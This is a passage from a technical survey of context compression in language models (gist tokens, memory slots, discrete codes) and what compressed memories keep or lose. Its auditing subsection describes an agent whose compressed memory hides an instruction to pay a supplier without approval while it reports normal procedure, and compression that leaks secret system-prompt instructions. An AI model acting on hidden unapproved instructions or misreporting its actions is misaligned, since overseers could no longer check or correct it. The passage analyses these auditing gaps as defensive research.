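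The secret-word experiment is encouraging because a soft prompt, like fine-tuning, changes the model's activations on the same text. Descriptions of the activations at the review's words might therefore reveal what the prompt makes the model look for. Activations at the prompt's own positions would probably be harder to describe accurately. The autoencoders learned from ordinary text, and a sparse autoencoder also trained on text could barely represent the activations at the positions of Maher's conciseness prompt. A verbaliser would write a fluent paragraph about such activations whether or not it was true.

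## What gist tokens keep and lose, judged by the model's answers

A language model that has only gist tokens in place of a long text can answer general questions about the text almost as well as it can with the full text. It does much worse at repeating something exactly, and under heavier compression it is more likely to miss a fact that has little to do with the rest of the text.

### How gisting works

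Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to compress instructions and follow them at the same time. The procedure is:

1. Add one new token, the gist token, to the vocabulary, and give it an embedding.
2. Put one or more copies of it between an instruction, such as "Translate this to French", and the text to work on, such as "The cat".
3. Change the attention mask, which sets the positions that each token can draw on. The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but the tokens after them can't.
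4. Train all the model's weights to produce the right answer, "Le chat". The instruction can now affect the answer only through the gist tokens, so the model has to learn to store the important parts there.
5. After training, run the model once on any new instruction, save the keys and values at the gist tokens, and discard the instruction.

The gist token's embedding is the same for every instruction, so its nearest word would be the same too. Everything specific to the instruction is in the saved activations, which have no nearest word in the usual sense. For each gist token, LLaMA-7B saves 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a key and a value for every layer. One could compare each vector with the keys or values that ordinary words produce at the same layer, but this would give 64 nearest words for one token and no rule for combining them.

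A single gist token worked about as well as ten. The hand-written test instructions average 26 tokens, so compressing them to one token gives the compression ratio of 26. Mu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the answers with those of a model trained without compression, so a score of 50% would mean equal quality. On the hand-written instructions, LLaMA-7B scored 45.8% with one gist token and 22.2% with no instruction. Replacing each instruction with the first token of its most distinctive keyword gave 24.6%, hardly better than no instruction, so one gist token evidently carried far more of the instruction than one ordinary token did.

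Some errors were failures to copy details exactly. One instruction listed categories for news headlines, including "Arts & Culture", and the model answered "Culture", which a person would accept but a program expecting one of the listed labels would not. Another answer, about making a table of contents, repeated the same subheading for hundreds of tokens. Mu and colleagues give these as examples and don't say how common such errors were. They warn that compression loses some of an instruction's nuance and advise developers to test it carefully before using it.

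### Longer texts

In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested gist tokens on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models read each text in segments of about 2,000 tokens. After each segment, they drop the raw text and keep only what they stored at the gist tokens.

The best design spread the gist tokens evenly through each segment and saved their keys and values at every layer. With Llama at a compression ratio of 4, it averaged 46.2 over all the long-text tasks, compared with about 30 for designs that put all the gist tokens at the end of a segment. The table shows Llama's results with the best design. The tasks use different scoring methods, so scores are comparable only within a row.

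| Task | No compression | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions about one long document | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Learning a task from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 36.4 |
| Summaries | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Code completion | 66.1 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
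| Exact recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

Exact recall tasks include finding one value in a long list of labelled values. Qwen's score on these tasks fell even further, from 81.8 to 15.5 at a compression ratio of 4.

Perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changes despite these losses. At a compression ratio of 4, Llama's perplexity on a collection of mathematical text was only 0.1 higher than without compression, probably because few words in ordinary text depend on an exact detail from thousands of tokens earlier.

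The good scores on retrieved documents may also overstate what the gist tokens kept. Many of those questions are trivia, which a model can sometimes answer from memory, and Deng and colleagues don't report how many Llama gets right without the documents.

### Which details go missing

The model made errors more often just after the start of a segment, a pattern Deng and colleagues call "lost by the boundary". At that point it has almost no raw text to work from and must rely on the gist tokens. When the researchers cut the context so that answers began right at a boundary, the model solved about 32% of a set of school maths problems, compared with just over 50% in the main tests.

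They call another pattern "lost if surprise". To test it, they took collections of documents mostly about one subject, such as the bishop John Peter Jukes, and inserted one sentence into the relevant document. The sentence gave beef burger as the special food of either Jukes or "Mr. Tree", who appears nowhere else. Other versions used an eight-digit number instead of a food. After compression had replaced the sentence with gist tokens, the researchers asked the model for the food or number.

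| Planted fact | Whose | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Main subject's | 89.8% | 50.7% | 26.0% | 19.6% |
| Food | Mr. Tree's | 89.6% | 35.8% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Number | Main subject's | 84.5% | 69.2% | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| Number | Mr. Tree's | 84.4% | 59.0% | 20.9% | 16.6% |

At a ratio of 4, the name made no difference, so questions about Mr. Tree aren't harder in themselves. At a ratio of 8, the model gave almost 30% fewer correct answers about Mr. Tree's food than about the main subject's. By a ratio of 32, the model missed most of the facts in both versions, which left little room for a difference. The test probably understates the effect of surprise, because a bishop's special food is already odd in a biography.

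The third pattern, "lost along the way", affects long items. Deng and colleagues asked models to repeat 32-digit identifiers. Without compression, a model that got the first four digits right nearly always got the rest right too. With compression, the share of identifiers with all 32 digits right was less than half the share with the first four right. A small error rate per digit is enough to cause such a drop. If a model gets each of the remaining 28 digits right 97.5% of the time, it completes only about 49% (0.975^28) of the identifiers it started correctly.

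These losses probably come from what the model learned to store. Training rewards gist tokens for helping to predict later text, which in most documents returns to the main subject but not to a stray remark. Lack of space can't explain the losses. At a ratio of 32, each gist token replaces 32 tokens, which take at most 32 × 17 = 544 bits to identify, and the keys and values saved for one gist token in Llama 3.1 8B take up about a million bits.

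Another possible cause is redundancy among the compression tokens. In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the slots in Ge and colleagues' memory-slot compressor drew on largely the same parts of the text, leaving other parts thinly covered. The compressor computes each slot's attention separately, and nothing in its design makes the slots cover different parts of the text.

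### Why gisting fails even without compression

Deng and colleagues tried two repairs. They trained each gist token so that a small decoder could rebuild the few tokens it replaced, and they gave more weight in training to words that depend on distant text. Together, these repairs raised Llama's exact recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at a compression ratio of 4, but recall stayed at about 13 at a ratio of 32. On texts twice as long, recall at a ratio of 4 fell to 34.9, compared with 88.7 without compression. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that these repairs narrow but don't close the gap with full attention.

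A simpler test suggested that the original gisting method had a more basic problem. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) gave the method as many gist tokens as the text had tokens. The model then only has to copy the text, so it should lose nothing. But with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gisting was noticeably worse than reading the text on every dataset except one of short instructions. On two datasets, the model did little better than if it hadn't seen the text at all.

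Simply averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens usually worked better than gisting, although averaging involves no learning in the compression step. Petrov and colleagues therefore looked for what prevented gist tokens from doing at least as well, and made three changes:

- The gist tokens passed on information one layer later than the model expected it. Moving the saved activations down a layer corrected this, but helped little.
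- One set of weights had to learn both to compress and to answer. Using a separate set for compression helped on most datasets.
- Each gist token had to find its own part of the text among hundreds or thousands of positions. Spreading the gist tokens through the text and letting each attend only to nearby tokens brought the method level with averaging at low ratios and ahead of it at higher ones.

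They also prove why the last change matters. Attention picks out a position partly by a vector that encodes where it is. If these vectors all have the same length and a fixed number of dimensions, some of them must get closer together as the text gets longer. Suppose the two closest are a distance ε apart. With bounded weights, their attention scores differ by at most Bε for some fixed B, so one gets at most e^(Bε) times as much attention as the other. As ε shrinks, this factor approaches 1, and the model can't copy from one position without mixing in the other. The proof doesn't give the text length at which this causes trouble, but in their experiments a single layer already did poorly with a few hundred positions when text length varied.

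The table shows the share of answers from the larger Gemma 2 9B that another Google model judged wrong. GistPool is the method with all three changes.

| Method | Fairy tales | English exam passages | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 18.2% | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Gisting, ratio 2 | 70.6% | 33.5% | 60.6% |
| Averaging, ratio 2 | 36.8% | 12.6% | 29.6% |
| GistPool, ratio 2 | 40.2% | 10.8% | 16.6% |
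| Gisting, ratio 10 | 72.8% | 29.0% | 57.2% |
| Averaging, ratio 10 | 57.6% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| GistPool, ratio 10 | 38.2% | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| No text | 71.8% | 24.8% | 65.6% |

On the exam passages, the model with gist tokens made more errors than the model with no text. GistPool did far better, but on both the exam passages and the fairy tales it still made about twice as many errors as the model with the full text. On both datasets, it also made slightly fewer errors at a compression ratio of 10 than at 2, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

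These gisting scores are much worse than those of Deng and colleagues, who also had trouble when all the gist tokens were at the end but did well after spreading them out. The amount of training may matter too, since Deng and colleagues used at least two billion tokens of general text, while Petrov and colleagues made only one to three passes over each set of questions. One drawback of GistPool is that its separate weights for compression double the size of the model.

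### Training without segments

*UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, gives a different cause for the boundary problem. During training in segments, a token near the end of a segment can attend to up to 2,000 tokens of raw text, which is usually enough to predict the next word. The model therefore gets little practice at using earlier gist tokens. In a trained model, the researchers found that most tokens attended little to compressed text from earlier segments, even in tasks where the answer was there.

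UniGist removes the segments. At any position in the document, a token can attend to all earlier gist tokens but only about the last 128 tokens of raw text, so the model has to use the gist tokens for anything further back. The table compares UniGist at a compression ratio of 4 with Activation Beacon, an earlier method that trains in segments, and with an uncompressed model trained on the same data. All three use Llama 3.1 8B.

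| Task | No compression | Activation Beacon | UniGist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved documents | 72.7 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Exact recall | 97.4 | 61.8 | 91.3 |
| Ranking documents | 48.4 | 34.4 | 45.5 |
| Summaries | 26.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |

With UniGist, the boundary effect disappeared, and perplexity was nearly the same at every position. Loss partway through long items must also have shrunk, since the recall tasks include long identifiers. But the main experiments don't repeat the test with Mr. Tree, and they use a compression ratio of 4, at which the earlier study found no effect of surprise. It is therefore unknown whether UniGist keeps surprising facts better at higher ratios.

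### What an answer can show

A correct answer is evidence that the gist tokens kept a fact only if the model couldn't have known or guessed it. Gemma 2 9B answered 75% of the English exam questions correctly without seeing the passage, so a score of 75% with gist tokens would be no evidence that they had kept anything. Planted numbers are a better test because a model has almost no chance of guessing eight digits. Even the 17% of correct answers at a ratio of 32 shows that some gist tokens kept the number.

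A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the fact may still be in the gist tokens in a form the model failed to use. Deng and colleagues trained two decoders to recover the original tokens from gist tokens at a compression ratio of 4. A one-layer decoder recovered 54% of them, and a full Llama model recovered 77%. Much of what the small decoder missed was therefore still in the gist tokens, and a better decoder than Llama might recover more.

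The model can also fail for reasons unrelated to compression. In *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compressed conversations into input vectors and had models answer questions about the conversations. Their main model answered only 49% of the questions correctly when given the relevant conversations uncompressed. For another model, part of the decline at high compression ratios came from badly formatted answers, not from missing information.

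*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) writes the two kinds of failure as a sum:

Pr(failure) = Pr(failure | erased) · Pr(erased) + Pr(failure | kept) · Pr(kept).

That paper studies methods that delete some tokens' keys and values and leave the rest unchanged, so an experimenter can check whether the tokens containing the answer were kept. Gist tokens can't be checked this way because each one mixes many words together. Asking the model questions measures only the total on the left.

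*Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied passages compressed into single tokens. Simple statistics of the vectors distinguished compressed tokens from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they didn't predict whether a compressed token had lost the information needed to answer a question. Predicting that required looking at the question as well.

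No finite set of questions can reveal everything in the gist tokens. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for questions chosen in the same way. An auditor who has never heard of Mr. Tree won't ask about his food. The auditor could ask the model to repeat everything it was told, but couldn't tell what the answer left out without the original text.

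### Auditing a compressed memory

Surprising content is often what matters to an auditor. Suppose an AI agent's memory covers 500 routine invoices and one instruction to pay a supplier without approval. If the gist tokens lose that instruction, the model may report that every payment followed the usual procedure. The memory would also pass most spot checks, because nearly all would concern routine invoices.

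If the gist tokens keep the message but the auditor's questions fail to bring it out, it can still influence what the agent does. That is worse than losing the message. A lost message has no further effect on the agent unless it was a restriction. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested system prompts that gave a model an ordinary task and told it to keep its instructions secret. The compression methods deleted parts of the cache instead of using gist tokens. As compression increased, the model began to reveal its instructions but did the ordinary task almost as well as before, so checking only the task would have missed the problem.

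A larger compressor may not help. *When Less is More* (2026) altered well-known facts in a text, compressed the text into memory slots and asked questions about the changes. At a compression ratio of 16, accuracy was 82% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor and 65% with a 90-billion-parameter one, although text rebuilt from the larger model's slots overlapped slightly more with the original. The larger compressors more often replaced a surprising statement with the usual one. For example, "the white strawberry" became "the red strawberry", a change that an auditor without the original would not notice.

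*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, recommends combining compressed memories with retrieval that a person can trace back to its source. Mao, Li and Fox (2026), in *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens*, built a system that could support this by keeping the original text and using the gist tokens as an index to it. For each new word, the model compares its query with the gist tokens and retrieves the full text of the passages that match best. The gist tokens therefore don't need to preserve exact details, but the model could still miss an odd sentence if the gist token for its passage doesn't reflect it. An auditor with access to the stored text could search for that sentence directly.

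## How much text a trained decoder rebuilds from memory slots

A trained decoder can rebuild ordinary prose almost word for word from memory slots at a compression ratio of 4. Reconstruction tests the whole text, unlike asking questions about it. But the decoder is a language model and fills gaps with likely words, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the slots stored everything in it.

### How the in-context autoencoder works

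Ge and colleagues built their compressor in 2023 from two copies of one Llama model. The encoder has a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which increases the parameter count by about 1%. The decoder is the unmodified model. Training works like this:

1. Append 128 memory tokens to a text of up to 512 tokens. Training adjusts their embeddings, which are the same for every text.
2. Run the whole sequence through the encoder and keep the final-layer outputs at the 128 memory positions. These outputs are the memory slots.
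3. Give the slots to the frozen decoder in place of the text, followed by a marker that signals reconstruction.
4. Measure the probability the decoder gives to each token of the original text, with teacher forcing, and adjust the encoder to raise it.
5. Train the encoder in the same way to help the decoder predict the text that comes next.

With m for the slots, w for the original text and o for its continuation, the two losses are

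reconstruction loss = −Σ log Pr(w_i | m, marker, w_1 … w_{i−1})

continuation loss = −Σ log Pr(o_j | m, o_1 … o_{j−1}).

Ge and colleagues added the second loss because they expected that slots trained only for reconstruction would generalise less well to other uses. The decoder's weights never change, so the encoder has to store the text in a form that an ordinary Llama can already use.

The seven-billion-parameter version rebuilt nearly all of texts up to about 300 tokens long. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score, which measures overlap in runs of one to four words, was above 98 out of 100, but the median reconstruction matched only about the first 60% of the text before its first mistake, at around token 300. With 64 or 32 slots, reconstructions of long texts were much worse.

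Most of the errors in the example that Ge and colleagues print are small, such as the loss of the word "language" from "large pretrained language models". A larger error changed the statement that one kind of learning "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning at the prediction level" to say that it "behaves like us to the same extent". Ge and colleagues compare the errors to those of a person reciting from memory, but a person who had understood the passage would be unlikely to make the larger one.

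### Why likely text is easier to store

Ge and colleagues also tested the compressor on 512-token texts that weren't ordinary prose. They made "patterned" text by replacing each token of a normal text with the next one in the vocabulary list.

| Text | Loss per token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Patterned | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Random tokens | 4.55 | 0.2 |

They see this as another resemblance to human memory. A simpler explanation is that the slots only have to store what the decoder can't predict. With 512 tokens of context, Llama's perplexity on ordinary text was about 9, so each new token adds about log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits. A page of 512 such tokens takes about 1,600 bits. A token drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so a random page of the same length takes nearly 7,700.

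The slots still stored a good deal of information about the random page. If Ge and colleagues drew the tokens evenly from the vocabulary, a decoder with no stored information couldn't have an average loss below ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. With the slots, the loss was 4.55 nats, a reduction of 8.4 bits per token, or about 4,300 bits for the page. That is more than twice what the decoder needed to rebuild a normal page almost perfectly, yet its reconstruction of the random page was worthless.

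Colaco and Lahjouji prove more generally that a memory holding less information than a task requires must produce errors, whatever its design. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found that autoencoders trained on web text also did badly on random tokens, and that training one on random tokens did not help. These compressors evidently depend on regularities in language.

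Random text is a useful control because the decoder can't rebuild it by guessing. But tests on random text measure how much a compressor can store, and don't show which parts of a normal page it stores.

### When the decoder has to continue from its own words

Teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens, makes guessing even easier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, retrained the in-context autoencoder using small Qwen3 models. On Wikipedia text at a compression ratio of 4, BLEU was 98 with teacher forcing. When the decoder had to continue from its own output, BLEU was 29 for texts of 100 tokens and 9 for texts of 500.

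The original autoencoder seems to have done better. The reconstruction printed by Ge and colleagues contains inserted words, such as "explains how language models as", which teacher forcing wouldn't normally produce because it ties each prediction to one position. So their decoder probably generated text freely without losing its place in the text. Their model was larger than the Qwen3 models, and the two teams may also have trained for different lengths of time.

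The slots can still hold the text when free writing collapses. The decoder in the Qwen3 experiment could hardly have guessed nearly every next word of a Wikipedia article without using them. It probably lost its place after an early mistake because its training never included its own errors. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their own compressor by gradually replacing up to half of the correct earlier tokens with the decoder's predictions. In free writing, that compressor had a BLEU score of 58 at 100 tokens and 38 at 500.

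Badger measured how well a decoder can predict text from the correct earlier tokens alone. An encoder turned each stretch of 256 tokens into one vector, and a decoder had to copy 512 tokens that the encoder had read. With teacher forcing, a model trained only to predict the next token got 43.7% of the copied tokens right, compared with 43.2% on text it hadn't seen before. Having the passage in memory made almost no difference, so the decoder guessed nearly all of the 43.7% from the earlier tokens it was given.

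When training also rewarded copying, accuracy rose to 86.1%. Badger trained another model for a harder version of the task, in which the decoder had the vectors but none of the earlier copied tokens. That model's accuracy was 50.6%.

### Compressing hundreds of tokens into one

In *500xCompressor*, Li, Su and Collier (2024) compressed up to 480 tokens into 16, 4 or 1, at ratios from 6 to 480. The frozen decoder receives the keys and values from every layer at the compression tokens, as in gisting, instead of only the final outputs. They trained the method on abstracts of scientific papers, using Llama 3 8B.

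The test abstracts came out after January 2024, and the model's training data ended in March 2023, so the decoder couldn't have memorised them. But the decoder could still guess some of the wording, because new abstracts follow familiar patterns and use familiar phrases.

The reconstructions scored 12 to 27 BLEU points higher than those from the in-context autoencoder trained on the same data. For both methods, reconstruction quality fell faster when the number of tokens dropped from 4 to 1 than when it dropped from 16 to 4. In question answering, the model kept 62% to 73% of the performance it had with the full text.

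One example compressed 96 tokens of a mathematics abstract into 4. The reconstruction changed a statement about "Kato complexes of logarithmic de Rham-Witt sheaves" into one about "Kato modules of logarithmic de Rham-Witt complexes". The vocabulary is still right, and someone without the original would need to know the subject to notice that the mathematical objects had changed. When the in-context autoencoder answered a question about the same abstract, it described a field of "positive characteristic zero", which is a contradiction.

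Li, Su and Collier give an example of a reconstruction error that doesn't carry over to answers. Their model reconstructed "complexes" as "modules" but used the correct word when answering a question. But the question began "What type of complexes", so the model could have taken the word from there.

Compressors that pass on only their final outputs lose accuracy at much lower ratios. In *When Less is More*, nine compressors of different sizes turned 256 tokens into 4 slots, a compression ratio of 64. The rebuilt text had BLEU scores of 17 to 33 out of 100, compared with 90 to 97 at a ratio of 4.

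### Measuring what there is to recover

To find out whether a badly rebuilt text is gone or just unreadable to the decoder, an experimenter can freeze the encoder and train a new decoder on its output. Badger did this for several kinds of encoder and reported an entropy ratio,

H_r = 1 − (decoder's loss) / ln V,

where V is the vocabulary size. A decoder that gives every token the same probability scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows Badger's results for transformers that compressed 512 tokens into the single vector at the last position. Here the decoder had no access to the correct earlier tokens.

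| What the encoder had learned | Entropy ratio | Tokens rebuilt correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.26 | 4.7% |
| To predict the next token | 0.31 | 5.0% |
| To match queries with documents | 0.29 | 5.3% |
| To rebuild the text | 0.62 | 33.5% |

The last vector of an encoder trained to predict text held little more recoverable text than that of an encoder with random weights. Badger's explanation is that predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping the rest. Far more training made little difference. A new decoder recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts from the last vector of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 5% in 512-token texts. In normal use Llama can still attend to every earlier position, so this doesn't mean that it forgets a text as it reads.

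Encoders trained to rebuild text can do much better than the table suggests. Badger also tested masked mixers, networks that combine positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention. A new decoder recovered 77% of 512 tokens from one mixer vector. When Badger trained the encoder and decoder together on 256-token texts, the mixer recovered 99.6% and the transformer 95.4%.

The table also shows that zero is too low a baseline for the entropy ratio. Even random weights gave 0.26, probably because common words are easy to guess. The baseline is far higher when the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens. In that setting, Badger's next-token model had an entropy ratio of 0.69, although it made almost no use of its memory in the copying test.

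Ye and colleagues used the same measure to compare three compressors at a ratio of 4. They froze each compressor and trained a new decoder with 158 million parameters to rebuild 512-token texts. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the decoder gave to the correct tokens.

| Compressor | Loss | Entropy ratio | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context autoencoder | 4.29 | 0.635 | 1.4% |
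| 500xCompressor | 4.18 | 0.645 | 1.5% |
| Ye and colleagues' own | 0.64 | 0.946 | 53% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their compressor preserves more information about the text. The gap is too large to be an accident, but the entropy ratio of 0.64 does not show that almost two-thirds of the text survived. The new decoder received the correct earlier tokens and could use them to guess the next one, and Ye and colleagues did not compare it with a decoder that had no compression tokens. Badger's model reached 0.69 almost entirely by guessing, although its smaller vocabulary makes the two figures only roughly comparable.

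A better score would be the share of the loss that the compression tokens remove:

(loss without them − loss with them) / loss without them.

If the same small decoder had a loss of 4.5 without any compression tokens, the in-context autoencoder would score 5% and Ye and colleagues' compressor would score 86%.

But the 5% figure greatly understates what the autoencoder's slots contain. In the same study, a Llama model using these slots scored 62.5 on the SQuAD questions, compared with 17.2 for a model with no passage. Some of that difference comes from training on the question format, but probably not all of it, so the slots must hold information that the new decoder couldn't turn into text.

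There are other reasons for the low scores. Ye and colleagues appear to have trained all the compressors to continue text and answer questions, without the reconstruction loss that Ge and colleagues used. For 500xCompressor, they also gave the new decoder only the final outputs instead of the keys and values that the method normally passes on. Ye and colleagues' own compressor builds each slot mainly from a short stretch of neighbouring tokens, an arrangement that a small decoder can probably learn easily.

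### Slots that cover the same words

Ye and colleagues partly blame the lost information on overlap between the autoencoder's slots. They measured this overlap from the slots' attention over 1,000 SQuAD passages. In one passage, most slots ignored the name "Marcus" and the number "4.", while many concentrated on "Broncos".

Their own method coordinates the slots by solving an optimal transport problem. Each token has a fixed amount of weight to distribute, and each slot must receive the same total. Within those limits, the method finds the distribution that best matches tokens to slots with similar content. The slots therefore can't all be filled with "Broncos". When they replaced this step with ordinary attention to nearby tokens, the average score on six question sets fell from 66.6 to 61.9.

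Overlapping attention is only indirect evidence of missing content, because two slots can attend to the same word and store different things about it. Ye and colleagues also looked only at the last layer, where the positions next to "Marcus" may already encode the name.

In *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of slots that PCC, an existing compressor, produced for the same text. The similarities had two peaks, with many between 0 and 0.2 and a long tail of very similar pairs. They interpret these pairs as redundancy.

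They also suggest that some of the slots with low similarity are noise. That is less convincing, because cosine similarity alone can't distinguish a slot with unique content from one with no content. Slots that store different parts of a text should have low similarity, and Liu and colleagues praise their own method for making slots more nearly orthogonal.

The method changes the attention mask so that each slot can attend directly only to its own block of text and to earlier slots. With this mask, the similarities formed a single peak, and the average score on four question sets rose from 48.8 to 52.0 at a compression ratio of 16.

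PCC had already developed part of this arrangement without the mask. Early in training, its slots attended to the whole text, but by the end each attended mostly to one continuous block. Each slot's vector was also most similar to the embeddings of the words in its block, so a reader could tell roughly which part of the text the slot came from. Liu and colleagues found no such pattern in the in-context autoencoder, so not every compressor lets a reader infer a slot's source from its position in the sequence.

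### Larger compressors and substituted facts

*When Less is More* tested Qwen3 and Llama compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, all feeding the same frozen eight-billion-parameter decoder. In both model families, the largest compressors tended to replace surprising facts with the usual ones.

Altered facts help control for guessing. If a text says that Einstein was born in France, a decoder that relies on likely text will answer Germany, so an answer of France is good evidence that the slots stored the altered fact. The researchers also asked for exact details of wording and relationships, such as who did what to whom. The table shows results at a compression ratio of 4.

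| Compressor | BLEU | Altered facts | Exact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 94 | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 97 | 74% | 69% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 90 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama, 90 billion | 97 | 71% | 64% |

In one example, the text described a blue-banded bee that shakes pollen loose from flowers. The largest Llama compressor's reconstruction instead described a honey bee and a flower that shakes its pollen onto the bee. The smallest Qwen3 compressor made only minor changes to the wording.

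A compressor can replace a crucial fact and still score about 99 out of 100 on BLEU. Changing one word in a 256-token passage affects that word and at most four of the four-word sequences BLEU compares, which lowers the score by about one point.

The decoder was the same in every case, so larger compressors must have done worse because of what they stored in the slots. The scores don't show whether a large encoder stored "honey bee" or only "bee", with the decoder adding "honey" because it is the usual kind.

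The paper looks for a cause in the geometry of the slots. It measures their effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the slots' total spread (the sum of their singular values) that lies along direction i. If the slots varied equally in 100 directions, the effective rank would be 100. Larger compressors had higher effective ranks, and once training had passed its early phase, a higher rank went with more substituted facts. The suggested reason is that broader representations keep the usual fact close to the stated one.

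Ye and colleagues treat a high effective rank as a good sign because it means that slots draw on different parts of the text. They calculated it for attention patterns, not the slots themselves, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Still, a high rank alone evidently doesn't indicate whether a memory is faithful.

The second proposed cause is that larger compressors left the decoder less certain about the next token, even when it was given the correct earlier tokens. This is hard to reconcile with their lower training loss, because a well-calibrated model's loss and uncertainty should fall together. The researchers describe both measures as diagnostic and don't claim a full causal explanation.

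The training settings could also be responsible. Every compressor used the same learning rate, although large models often need a lower one. The researchers tried different balances between reconstruction and continuation, but reported results only for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter compressors. They did rule out too small a decoder as the cause, because the 32-billion-parameter compressor still did worse than the 4-billion one when they paired it with a decoder of its own size.

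### Codes from a fixed list

Li, Wang and colleagues tried storing text as codes from a fixed list. Their encoder adds about 8,000 new tokens, called Z-tokens, to a Qwen3 model's vocabulary and represents each text as a sequence of them. The encoder sets the length of each sequence, with a penalty for missing a target length. Less predictable passages tended to get more Z-tokens, as one would expect if the decoder can fill in the predictable parts.

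Although the list of codes is finite, a dictionary with one entry for each code would fail for much the same reason as nearest-word projection. The decoder interprets each code using all the other codes and the text it has already written, so the same code can produce different words in different contexts. The encoder can also write the same sentence as several different sequences. Some codes do recur with related meanings. For instance, a sentence about a government's economic reforms and another about officials restructuring public finances shared two codes.

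To show that the codes aren't arbitrary, the researchers compared the passages in which each code appeared. The average similarity was 0.75, where identical passages score 1. They don't report the average for randomly chosen passages, which could also be high because language models such as BERT often give fairly similar vectors to unrelated texts.

Discrete codes have one advantage over vectors, which is that their maximum storage is easy to calculate. A code from a list of about 8,000 holds at most 13 bits. At the nominal compression ratio of 4, the encoder used one code for every 5.1 tokens, so it stored at most 2.5 bits per token. Identifying a token in Qwen3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. At least 85% of the information needed to identify each token must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as the decoder's knowledge of language and, with teacher forcing, the correct earlier tokens.

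The same count raises doubt about the reported BLEU of 99 on Wikipedia. The Qwen3 models in the study had perplexities of 17 to 30 on Wikipedia text, or about 4 to 5 unpredictable bits per token. It is hard to see how 2.5 bits could be enough for near-perfect reconstruction. These articles may have been more predictable to the decoder than the perplexities suggest, perhaps because the models had seen them in training. Repeating the test on articles written after the models' training data ended would help settle this.

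## Compressors trained to give answers, not to rebuild text

A compressor rewarded only for good answers can discard any part of a text that the answers don't depend on. Its vectors may still contain the rest, but the training doesn't require them to. Developers of recent systems have mostly scored answers without checking how much of the text someone could recover from the vectors.

### What each loss rewards

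The reconstruction loss, which the in-context autoencoder used, is low when the decoder can rebuild the original text, w, from its compressed vectors, m. Two other common losses depend on a question, q. Let a be the correct answer, and let r be the answer that the full-context model gives, meaning a language model that reads the uncompressed text. The two losses are

answering: −Σ log Pr(a_t | m, q, a_1 … a_{t−1})

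matching: Σ KL( Pr(· | w, q, r_1 … r_{t−1}) ‖ Pr(· | m, q, r_1 … r_{t−1}) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose two pages about a treaty are identical except for the name of a witness. If the compressor gives both pages the same vectors, the decoder can't determine the name, and the reconstruction loss rises. The answering loss stays the same unless a training question depends on the witness. The matching loss is slightly stricter, because the compressor also has to keep details that only slightly change the full-context model's confidence in its answer.

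The text used for matching predictions matters as much as the loss. Matching on short answers leaves most of the page untested. But when the text is a copy of the page, a model that can see the page predicts it almost with certainty, so matching those predictions amounts to reconstruction.

None of these losses penalises extra detail, so a compressor trained to give answers might still keep the witness's name, for instance because it learned to rebuild text earlier in training.

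### One vector per document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model. Many search systems already store a vector for each document, called a retrieval embedding, which they compare with the question. A 2024 method called xRAG replaces the document's text with this embedding, which a small network called the bridge converts into a single input vector for the language model. Only the bridge's weights change during training. The bridge first learns to make the language model restate the document, then to help the model with tasks such as answering questions.

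Because of that first stage, xRAG isn't a pure example of training for answers. Its main limitation may be the retrieval embedding, which comes from a model trained to match queries with documents. Badger found little recoverable text in vectors from an encoder trained that way.

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, measured what xRAG keeps. They had Mistral-7B rebuild 450 texts that the bridge hadn't seen in training, and scored the results with BERTScore, which gives credit for paraphrases as well as exact words. They also counted how many of the originals' named entities, such as people, places and dates, appeared in the reconstructions.

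| Length of text | One vector for the whole text | One vector per sentence |
|---|---|---|
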